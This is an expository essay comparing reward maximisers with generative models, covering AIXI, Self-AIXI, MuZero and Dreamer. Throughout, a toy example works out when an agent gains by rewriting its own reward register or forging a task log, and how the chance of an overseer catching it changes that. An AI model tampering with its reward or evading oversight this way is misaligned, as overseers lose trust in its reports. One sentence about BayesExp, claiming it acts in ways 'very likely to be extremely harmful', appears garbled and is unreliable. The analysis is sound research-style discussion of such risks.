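# Reward maximisers and generative models, and whether the difference changes AI risk

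## Reward, prediction and three questions to ask of any system

A reward maximiser chooses an action because it predicts that the action will bring the highest total of some numerical score. A generative model learns the probabilities of its data, often human writing, and produces output by sampling from them. People disagree about whether the two carry different risks, and much of the disagreement arises because they use "optimises reward" to mean several things, some of which can be true of a system while others are false.

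### Acting for reward

The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent interacts in steps with an environment, meaning everything outside the agent. At each step the agent receives an observation (a camera image, a board position, a message), takes an action, and then receives a reward, which is a single number. A delivery robot might receive 1 for each parcel it delivers and −5 for each collision. The agent acts according to a rule called its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. A policy can be a lookup table, a neural network or a lengthy search, because the definition does not specify how the probabilities are produced.

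The return is the sum of rewards over a stretch of time. With a horizon of $m$ steps it is

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_m .$$

Where a task has no natural end, the usual practice is to count later rewards for less, with a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so discounting works rather like a time horizon without a sharp cutoff. Since the results of actions are uncertain, an agent can compare actions in advance by their expected return, which is the average return over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

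By convention, this formalism treats the calculation of reward as part of the environment, because the reward defines the task and the agent should not be able to set it at will. In a mathematical problem this separation holds by stipulation, but in a physical machine the reward is a number stored in memory, and that memory is part of the world the agent's actions affect.

Training a system is also distinct from running it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high reward more probable. When the system runs, in the simplest case, the parameters stay fixed and the policy turns observations into actions; there may be no reward signal. Other systems keep learning while they run, and planners, which use a model of the world to compare courses of action, can use predicted reward directly in each choice.

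### Predicting the next item

A generative model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a sentence (in practice the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words). Given the items so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next item, $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. After "the kettle began to", a decent model of English might give "boil" a probability of 0.5 and "whistle" 0.3, and spread the rest over thousands of other words. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the prediction loss, a penalty that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the word that actually came next. To generate text, a program picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A generative language model trained only in this way, before any training on instructions or reward, is called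 a base model.

A base model can also be described as a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. This allows the two kinds of system to be compared in the same terms. The base model is still not a reward maximiser, because no part of the process involves reward.

### Three questions

The phrase "optimises reward" runs together three questions:

1. What does the training procedure select for?
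2. What does the system compute when it acts?
3. What would the system choose if reward and task came apart?

A recent formal set-up helps with what training selects for. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) writes $R(x,y)$ for the intended reward of giving output $y$ to input $x$, and $\hat{R}(x,y)$ for the proxy reward that the optimisation actually uses. Each policy then has two averages:

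$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad \hat{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(x,y)].$$

Training pushes towards policies with a high $\hat{J}$, and the developers hope that $J$ rises with it. The paper admits that the true reward is an idealisation. An outside observer can calculate $\hat{J}$ for any policy, even one that flips a coin, so a high $\hat{J}$ shows that a policy scores well but not whether anything inside the policy represents the score.

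*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) is about what goes on inside a trained model. It addresses two separate questions: when the model will itself be an optimiser, and how its objective will then differ from the loss it was trained under. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser under this definition, because although people optimised its shape and it holds water in very effectively, it runs no search of its own.

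Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, thinks that this definition leaves out too much. Selection, in Demski's sense, means trying out many options, getting feedback on each and keeping the best; training a neural network is an example. Control means steering along a single path, where every decision counts and nothing can be taken back, as a guided missile does. A controller may contain a search, but it need not, and Demski warns that a controller without one might still push powerfully towards some outcome. That seems right, and it means that an answer about internal computation is not yet an answer about how effective a system is. (Demski also concedes that the distinction is more a pair of clusters than a formal definition, and that some systems need looking at in both ways.)

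What a system would choose is a question about behaviour. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably takes reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward. The agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for it. A reward maximiser, by contrast, chooses actions because it expects them to bring the highest return. A policy that takes reward out of habit, without calculating anything about the future, would therefore be a "reward optimizer" but not a reward maximiser.

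A system's performance in training often doesn't show what it would choose. Suppose an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object around (an example adapted from Turner). Training then selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Three policies, each pursuing one of these, would earn identical scores until somebody changed the goal's colour or broke the link between goal and reward.

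Such breaks arise in ordinary cases. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions are rarely perfect, and that they often mix what people want for its own sake with what people believe will help them get it. A programmer who wants a chess program to win, and who believes that capturing pieces helps, might reward it for captures. That belief is a sound rule of thumb, but the program would then be rewarded for taking a queen even in a game it goes on to lose.

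### A thermostat, a chess engine and a text predictor

Three familiar devices show how far the answers can diverge.

An engineer designed the thermostat to keep a room at, say, 20 degrees, and no training was involved. In Demski's description it has a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting the temperature when the reading is off. It does not compare possible futures. Suppose the reward is a reading of 20 degrees and the task is to keep the room warm. If somebody puts a candle under the sensor, the heater will stay off while the room gets cold. In that sense the thermostat follows the reading at the expense of the task. But it would never fetch a candle. Acting to produce a false signal is a different disposition from responding to one, and it requires much more machinery.

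A classical chess engine searches through legal moves and successive replies, evaluates the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best score. Whether the evaluation comes from a programmer or from training, the engine computes something very like a maximum at each turn. If the evaluation counts only captured pieces, the engine will take the queen even if that loses the game, so it puts its score above the task. But if the results of its games are stored in an editable file on the same computer, the engine will leave the file alone, because its options are chess moves and its model of the world is a board. Even a system that explicitly maximises a score will therefore interfere with that score only if interference is among its options and its model connects interference with the quantity it maximises.

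Training selected the text predictor's parameters for accurate probabilities. When the predictor runs, it calculates a distribution over the next token, and a program samples from that distribution. It is slightly odd to ask what the predictor would choose if reward and task conflicted, since it has no reward. One can still give it a story in which a machine discovers that it could edit its own score. The continuation will depend on how such stories tend to go, how the opening lines portray the machine, and chance in the sampling. The same model might write about a machine that edits its score on one run and a machine that refuses to do so on the next.

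Leading language models in 2026 fit neither pure description, which is why the three questions are useful. Developers first train a base model to predict text. They then train it further on reward. A grader, such as a set of unit tests, a reward model or a human rater, scores the outputs, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The finished model still computes a probability for each next token, but the text it writes before an answer can include a comparison of plans or a remark about what the grader will accept. We cannot tell from its training history what it would choose if getting reward and doing the task required different actions. Turner acknowledged this gap in 2022, noting that a pretrained language model brings different initial computations to reinforcement learning and that the essay had not tried to analyse them.

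### The register example

For example, suppose a system has $m$ steps. At each step, it can work or rewrite the register, the piece of memory that stores its reward. If it works, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Rewriting takes one step, for which the system receives 0. It then receives 1 at every later step, whatever it does.

Always working has an expected return of $0.8m$. Rewriting first gives $m - 1$.

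| Steps ($m$) | Always working | Rewriting first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 100 | 80 | 99 |

The rewrite loses 0.8 of expected reward at once and gains 0.2 on each later step, so four later steps make up the loss. The two courses therefore have equal expected reward at $m = 5$, and rewriting has more at any longer horizon. Over ten steps, rewriting immediately gives an expected reward of 9, working once and then rewriting gives 8.8, and each further step of delay lowers the total by another 0.2.

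The two courses earn equal reward at $m = 1/(1-p)$ steps, where $p$ is the probability that work succeeds. That is 2 steps for $p = 0.5$ and 100 steps for $p = 0.99$. A system whose work never fails gains nothing by rewriting the register, however long it runs. Discounting gives a similar result. With $p = 0.8$ and an endless run, always working is worth $0.8/(1-\gamma)$ and rewriting first is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so rewriting first is better when $\gamma$ is above 0.8.

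The example favours rewriting by assuming that it always works and that nobody notices. In practice, an overseer might catch the system straight away and cut off all further reward. Over ten steps, a one-in-nine chance of this is enough to lower the expected return of rewriting from 9 to 8, which removes its advantage.

The people who built the system wanted the work done. If the system always works, it succeeds eight times out of ten on average. After a rewrite, the register gives the same reward whether the system works or idles, so the return no longer gives it a reason to work.

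We can predict a system's behaviour from the payoff totals of 8 and 9 only if something in the system, or in the process that shaped it, responds to them. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined as a maximiser of expected reward over all computable environments, calculates such totals by definition. A planner calculates them if its model includes the register. A policy trained by policy gradient, which makes actions more probable when reward follows them, may never have tried the rewrite. A base model has only a text that describes the situation, while a language model trained further on reward also has a history of graded answers. Each of these systems will face the same ten steps.

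## AIXI, the ideal Bayesian reward maximiser

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent and cannot be run as a program. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting any computable sequence with the rule from decision theory that an agent should take the action with the highest expected return. The result is the purest case of a reward maximiser. Removing the decision rule leaves a predictor that is an ideal generative model.

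### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff induction starts from a sequence of bits and gives a probability for the next one. It uses every program that could have produced the sequence so far. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, which is an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random coin flips in place of a program. A particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The probability that the machine's output begins with the string $x$ is then

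$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs whose output starts with $x$ and continues in any way at all. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more. To predict, divide $\xi(x0)$ by $\xi(x)$, which gives the probability that the next bit is 0. This is Bayesian updating in a very plain form: when a bit arrives, the programs that would have printed the other bit drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights.

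Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and repeats "01" forever. The other is 16 bits long and prints 010101 followed by nothing but ones. Their weights stand at 64 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 64/65, or about 98.5%. If a 1 arrives instead, the shorter program is out at once, however simple it was. (In the real sum infinitely many programs remain at every stage, which is where the trouble with computing it begins.)

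Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, derives a bound on the predictor's total error. The error at each step is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability that the predictor gave to the correct bit. Over the whole infinite sequence, these errors add up to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the true sequence. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 347. A step on which the predictor gives the correct bit only an even chance adds 0.25, so there can be at most 1,386 such steps. A similar bound holds for random sources whose probabilities are computable, and the predictor's probabilities then converge on the true ones. A program that sampled from $\xi$ one symbol at a time would come to produce text with the statistics of whatever source its input came from. No base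 model can do better in the long run, and in this sense Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal generative model.

### Adding actions and rewards

At each step $k$ an agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which is its observation and its reward $r_k$ together. Hutter adapts the predictor by letting the programs read the agent's actions and print percepts in response. A program $q$ of this kind is a complete hypothesis about the environment, rewards included, and it still has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. AIXI with a lifetime of $m$ steps then takes the action

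$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\bigl(r_k+\dots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print exactly these percepts given these actions. The percepts include those AIXI has already received, so a program that conflicts with them contributes nothing, and AIXI needs no separate updating step. The bracket holds the return on one imagined future. Each $\sum_e$ averages over what the environment might send back, and each $\max_a$ picks the best action at that later step, given everything AIXI would have seen by then. The $\arg\max$ on the left picks the action to take now.

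Because AIXI's formula alternates between maximum and average, it lets each action depend on what the agent has already observed. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and at the second of two steps the agent can guess which side is up for a reward of 1. At the first step it can either look under the cup or collect a certain reward of 0.3. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would value looking at 0.5, since it couldn't use what it saw. AIXI values looking at 1, which beats the 0.8 it would expect from collecting the 0.3 and guessing blind. It therefore explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up to get it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with agents that receive a bonus for novelty. AIXI has no such bonus and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about the environment.

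AIXI values reward from the start because the return is part of the formula that defines it. Experience changes only the weights of the programs, that is, AIXI's beliefs about which actions bring reward. A trained policy may or may not come to pursue the reward it was trained on, but AIXI takes whichever course has the most expected reward, even when that course doesn't accomplish the intended task.

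### One operation apart

Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI's inner sum as Solomonoff's distribution with actions added, and the whole model as passive prediction extended to active agents. AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor can predict equally well but turn their predictions into actions differently. Suppose both receive the full transcripts, including actions, of many earlier workers at the register, and the predictor chooses its next action by sampling from its prediction. If 3% of those workers rewrote the register at the first step, and nothing in the transcripts marks out which ones, the predictor will come to rewrite it about 3% of the time, whether or not rewriting raises its expected return. AIXI would use the same transcripts as evidence about what rewriting does, and then rewrite always or never, depending on which has the higher expected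 return.

Most of AIXI's knowledge would also come from its predictive half. Hutter describes a teacher who shows the agent pairs of questions and correct answers, then poses questions and rewards correct replies. A short program that predicts the examples must already encode the relation between questions and answers. The agent then needs only a small, constant amount of reward information to learn that it should give the answers the examples would lead it to expect. Without the examples, it would have to learn the relation from the rewards. If the relation takes 10,000 bits to describe and each reward is a single bit, that would take at least 10,000 graded replies. Hutter's argument is informal, but it suggests that a system can get nearly all its knowledge from prediction and still be entirely a reward maximiser.

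### The register, when AIXI is unsure

In the register example, the rewrite always worked. AIXI would have to judge from its surviving programs whether it will work. Let $p$ be the share of their weight on programs in which rewriting works, and suppose that after a failed attempt AIXI can go back to work, having lost one step. Work still succeeds 80% of the time.

Always working is worth $0.8m$. Rewriting first gives $m-1$ if it works and $0.8(m-1)$ if it does not, so its expected return is

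$$p(m-1) + (1-p)\,0.8\,(m-1) = (m-1)(0.8+0.2p).$$

This exceeds $0.8m$ when $0.2p(m-1) > 0.8$, or

$$p > \frac{4}{m-1}.$$

| Steps ($m$) | AIXI rewrites if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 21 | 20% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

The threshold falls so fast because a longer run raises the gain from a successful rewrite but not the cost of a failed one.

The value of $p$ depends on program lengths. Suppose two programs fit everything AIXI has seen: an 18-bit one in which the register is locked and a 20-bit one in which it is not. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so $p$ is 20%, and AIXI rewrites the register if it has more than 21 steps. Both programs give the same probabilities for what happens when AIXI does ordinary work, so even a thousand successful tasks would leave $p$ at 20%. Evidence such as a manual describing the memory layout would change it. Whether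 and how a real agent of this type would seize its reward depends on further assumptions, such as whether its overseers can respond.

### What "optimal" means

According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior (the program weights before any data), though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. This optimality claim is true almost by definition, since AIXI is the policy that maximises that average.

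Hutter acknowledges that no active agent can have a stronger guarantee like the predictor's error bound. For example, an agent's first action might lead either to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever, with no hint in advance which is which. If the agent guesses wrong, it gets no reward from then on and cannot use what it learned, whereas a predictor that guesses wrong makes one error and moves on to the next symbol. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, traces the difficulty of proving AIXI optimal to this shift from passive prediction to action, and proves that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal in a certain sense.

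Hutter had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy, because every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. To see why, suppose a rival beats a given policy in some environment. There is a point where the two first choose differently and the rival does better. We can construct a second environment that replays the history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. This environment is computable, so it is in the class, and the rival does worse in it.

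Their other results concern the choice of the machine $U$. The choice matters little for a predictor, because any universal machine can run another's programs after a translation of fixed length, which adds only a constant to the error bound. AIXI has no similar guarantee. Leike and Hutter build a machine that reads $m$ bits before each program and uses them to scramble the agent's first $m$ actions. All scramblings have equal weight, so these actions do not affect the agent's expected reward, and every policy is optimal if the agent's lifetime is $m$.

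The "dogmatic prior" is more instructive. Pick any computable policy, and add to the mixture an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy and pays 0 forever after the first departure. An agent that follows the policy never sees anything to count against this threat, so its belief in the threat never falls. With a parameter of 0.01, Leike and Hutter's construction puts 99% of the weight on the threatening environment. AIXI then conforms as long as it expects the policy to bring an average reward above 0.01. One of their examples is a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and earns an average reward of 1/3. AIXI with this prior would stick to it, although flipping a coin would earn 1/2. (With a horizon of a single step, AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction. No threat about the future can deter an agent that cares only about its next reward.)

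The register shows the same effect on a small scale. If failure is a trap rather than recoverable, the rewrite ends all reward for good with probability $h$ and otherwise works. Rewriting is then worth $(1-h)(m-1)$, compared with $0.8m$ for work. Once $h$ reaches 20%, no horizon is long enough to make rewriting worthwhile. When AIXI could return to work after a failure, a long enough horizon justified the attempt at any positive $p$. So what a long-lived maximiser does can depend on a belief that it will never test. A proposed design called Golden Handcuffs deliberately uses a pessimistic belief of this sort as a restraint.

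How much these results count against AIXI as an ideal depends partly on whether the machines behind them are natural. Leike and Hutter regard their machines as unnatural, and the scrambling machine has to be rebuilt for each lifetime, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One possible test is whether the chosen machine and some reference machine can imitate each other with short translations. The dogmatic machine passes in one direction, since at a parameter of 0.01 it needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translation in the other direction must include the whole policy, but it is also short if the policy is simple. In any case, we would still have to decide which reference machine counts as natural.

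AIXI still has some guarantees. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy, so it learns about the parts of the world it visits. In a restricted class of environments where no action makes anything permanently unreachable, a Bayesian agent whose effective horizon grows without limit approaches the best possible behaviour. For the general case, Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent with extra exploration built in, whose performance approaches the optimum on average over time whatever machine it uses. It achieves this by taking actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

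### What AIXI cannot contain, and what a computer can

In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two machines that exchange symbols, and neither can access the other's working memory. AIXI's hypotheses can therefore include programs in which an action changes the register, because the register affects only the percepts AIXI receives. They can also include programs in which an action brings reward 0 forever, but none in which an action alters the computation that chooses AIXI's actions. Genewein and colleagues point to the related flaw that AIXI cannot represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world, because its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not.

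AIXI is incomputable, and it is harder to approximate than Solomonoff's predictor. One can approximate the predictor by running all programs in parallel and adding up weights as matching output appears, which gives a figure that rises towards the true one. Hutter thought in 2003 that some similar procedure would eventually settle on AIXI's action, even if nobody could tell when it had. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no procedure does this, but that one exists for a version of AIXI that may fall short of the best expected reward by a small fixed amount.

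Hutter's own computable substitute is AIXItl. In each cycle it runs every program of at most $l$ bits for at most $t$ steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXItl considers only programs for which it can find a formal proof that the estimate never exceeds the true expected reward, then follows the one with the highest estimate. By Hutter's measure it is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits of time and length, but each cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, and $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$ at 100 bits. A bad choice of machine can harm AIXItl too. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, constructs a prior that stops it from taking any action at all.

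Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first version of AIXI that runs in practice, described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. For prediction, they replaced the set of all programs with Context Tree Weighting, an efficient way to average over a large family of predictors that look only at recent symbols. For planning, they replaced the full series of maxima and averages with a tree search that samples possible futures. They report encouraging results on a range of small problems with chance events and hidden information, including some success at simple games such as a partially observable Pac-Man. This is a long way from general intelligence, and Genewein and colleagues grant that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. But they also describe the pretraining of large language models as a resource-bounded approximation to universal prediction. On this view, developers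 have built something like the first half of AIXI at scale. The next step under the theory would be to add explicit planning, though it is unclear how far present models, which are trained further on reward, have learned to plan implicitly.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI's predictor says nothing about AIXI's own future actions, because the later maxima determine them. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces most of those maxima with a prediction. It keeps a second mixture, $\zeta$, over policies that might describe its own behaviour. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), a paper that links AIXI to a measure of an agent's influence over its surroundings, explains that each policy in the mixture gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts what the agent does. After a history $h$, Self-AIXI takes the action

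$$\arg\max_{a}\; Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a),$$

where $Q$ is the expected return from taking $a$ now and afterwards behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. One maximum remains, over the present action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning may work in a similar way, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will in fact follow.

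This moves most of the computation into the predictor, and it can change the behaviour. In the register example with ten steps and $p$ at 20%, always working is worth 8 and rewriting first is worth 7.56, so AIXI works. But if Self-AIXI's self-model assigns probability 1 to rewriting at the next opportunity, the agent compares rewriting now with working now and rewriting at the second step. The second option is worth only 7.52, so it rewrites immediately, as predicted. It never considers always working, because it does not expect to follow that plan. In this toy case, a self-model that predicted steady work would have led it to work. If the agent also samples its current action from $\zeta$ instead of maximising, it becomes a generative model of its own past behaviour.

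Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and remove the separation between agent and environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, and the agent predicts both its actions and its percepts with a single distribution. The agent can include itself in its hypotheses because it uses a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about what programs will output, even when those programs consult the same oracle. The oracle answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. The agent treats its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it therefore takes its own cooperation as a sign that the copy will cooperate too, and so it cooperates, whereas standard game theory recommends defection.

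For the register, this changes which probability the agent uses. Suppose the agent knows of 100 earlier cases with agents like itself. In 20 the register could be rewritten, and 10 of those agents rewrote it. In the other 80 it was locked, but 2 agents still tried. The chance that a given register is writable is 20%, but of the 12 agents that attempted a rewrite, 10 (83%) had a writable register. An agent that considers only what its action will cause uses 20%, which is below the 44% threshold for ten steps, so it works instead of attempting a rewrite. An agent that treats its choice as evidence uses 83% and tries to rewrite the register. That may be sensible if its choice is based on the same information the earlier agents had, but it is a mistake if they knew something it does not.

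The joint predictor is closer to current language models than AIXI is, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, because a model that has learned from transcripts predicts both actions and percepts. They note one difference, which is that further training on reward usually uses the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for the policy, not to forecast the future and choose actions based on the forecast.

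### Utilities other than reward

The other recent change keeps the maxima but applies them to a different quantity. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, a rule that gives a number to each possible history of actions and percepts. They do this partly for safety, since a drive for reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power to its creators' detriment, whatever rewards the creators chose to give. The function must be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to it. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing at step $t$ gives a utility of $1-1/t$. The agent ought to press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

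A general utility function also raises the question of how to interpret programs in the mixture that stop printing percepts, which can be ignored for ordinary AIXI. Because of these programs, the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter make the second reading precise with a rule that assumes the worst continuation. The two readings agree when rewards are never negative and can be 0, because death and the worst possible future then both have value 0. Otherwise they can diverge. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, a risky one gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time, and each step counts half as much as the one before. If the missing probability is death, always taking the risky action has value 2/3, compared with 1 for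 always taking the safe one. If it is ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, which raises the value of always taking the risky action to 4/3.

Suppose the utility function counts finished tasks and ignores the register. Rewriting the register then loses the agent 0.8 of a task and gains it nothing, whatever $p$ and the horizon are, so the agent works. But a utility function on histories can depend only on what the agent perceives. If the agent learns about finished tasks from a log file that it can write to, a false entry adds as much utility as a true one. If $p$ is now the probability that the forgery succeeds, the threshold is again $4/(m-1)$.

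## Planners that search for rewarding actions

AIXI weighs every program that fits its history and looks ahead to the last step of its lifetime. A practical planner uses one model of the world and a limited search. It looks some steps ahead, then estimates the reward still to come after that point.

### How a planner chooses

A planner has a world model, which takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation and the reward. It also has a value estimate, which takes a situation and predicts the return from there on. To choose an action, the planner

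1. proposes some candidate actions for the current situation;
2. uses the world model to predict where each one leads, then proposes further actions from there, so that a tree of possible futures grows;
3. stops each branch at some depth $d$ and applies the value estimate to the situation at its end;
4. adds up the numbers along each branch and takes the first action of the best one.

After seeing what actually happens, it starts again from the new situation. The total for a branch is

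$$\hat G = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{d-1}\hat r_d + \gamma^{d}\,\hat v(s_d),$$

where the hats mark estimates.

Searching a full tree is usually impractical. With 30 legal moves in each position, a tree ten moves deep has about 590 trillion branches. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), uses a neural network to decide which branches to explore. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. The rules of the game serve as the world model. Each search consists of many simulated games, which favour moves with a high probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. AlphaZero then picks its real move according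 to how often the simulations visited each one. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the champion program Stockfish, and lost none of the 100 games they played.

The search also supplies the training data. Training adjusts the network so that its probability for each move is closer to the share of search visits that move received, and its value estimate is closer to the actual result of the game. Later searches then start from better guesses.

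MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, has to learn its world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a design in which one network turns the observations into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers, and another predicts the reward and the next hidden state that would follow a given action. The model is trained only to predict reward, value and the moves that the search will favour, so the hidden state doesn't have to describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

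At each point in the tree, MuZero's simulations follow the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average return found so far, $P$ is the probability the network gives the action, $N$ is the number of earlier simulations that passed through this point and $N(a)$ is how many of them took action $a$. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. This means that an action the network considers improbable may never get a hearing. Suppose the network gives rewriting the register a probability of 1%, that work has a value of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that untried actions start at 0. The search would then run about 3,400 simulations before it tried the rewrite once. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. (During training, the program adds noise to the probabilities so that some unlikely moves get a trial anyway.)

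### Maximising an estimate

Every term in a branch's total is an estimate, so a planner maximises the return that its model and value estimate predict. Actual reward affects the choice only through what the planner has learned from it.

Take the register example with ten steps and no discounting. Suppose the model predicts the effects of the rewrite correctly, but the value estimate assumes that every step beyond depth $d$ will bring the 0.8 of ordinary work. Always working then comes to 8 at any depth. Rewriting first brings 0 for the rewrite, $d-1$ for the other steps inside the search and $0.8(10-d)$ for the rest:

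$$(d-1) + 0.8(10-d) = 7 + 0.2d.$$

This is more than 8 only if $d$ exceeds 5.

| Search depth ($d$) | Estimate for working | Estimate for rewriting first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 |

The same threshold applies to longer runs. Over 100 steps, rewriting first would bring 19 more reward than working, but a planner with a search depth of 4 would keep working to the end.

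But a shallow search prevents the rewrite only while the estimated value of a rewritten register is too low. Suppose the planner sometimes rewrites the register while exploring, and training gradually raises that estimate from 0.8 towards 1 per remaining step. Once it passes 8/9, even a search of depth 1 favours the rewrite, because the estimated total for the nine remaining steps is more than 8. So a planner that keeps learning can start to tamper without searching any deeper.

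A mistaken model can also lead a planner to attempt a rewrite that reduces its reward. If the register is locked but the model predicts that it is writable, a planner of depth 10 will attempt the rewrite, expecting a total reward of 9. It can then collect at most 7.2 on average from the remaining nine steps.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found signs of such limits when they gave MuZero more time to search. In Go, MuZero kept up with a search that used the true rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than its searches during training. In Atari, the gains from a longer search were much smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulations. This may be because the learned model was less accurate in Atari, since a longer search finds the best branch in the model more reliably but doesn't correct the model's errors.

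### Planning during training

A system can also do its planning in advance. Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a world model and then uses it to train a policy on predicted futures. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version. Its world model generates sequences 16 steps long. A second network, the critic, estimates the return beyond those steps, and a third, the actor, learns to choose actions that raise the total return. When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it samples from the actor "without lookahead planning". Using the same settings throughout, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data.

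The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes Dreamer's approach as background planning. It notes that Dreamer grew out of PlaNet, an earlier agent that planned while acting. AlphaZero and MuZero also search at every move. Dreamer's three networks would cover all ten steps of the register example in a single predicted sequence. If the world model predicted the effects of the rewrite correctly, the actor would learn to rewrite, and would then do so without calculating any totals. If somebody locked the register, a planner with an up-to-date model would go back to work at the next step, whereas Dreamer's actor might keep trying to rewrite until further training changed it.

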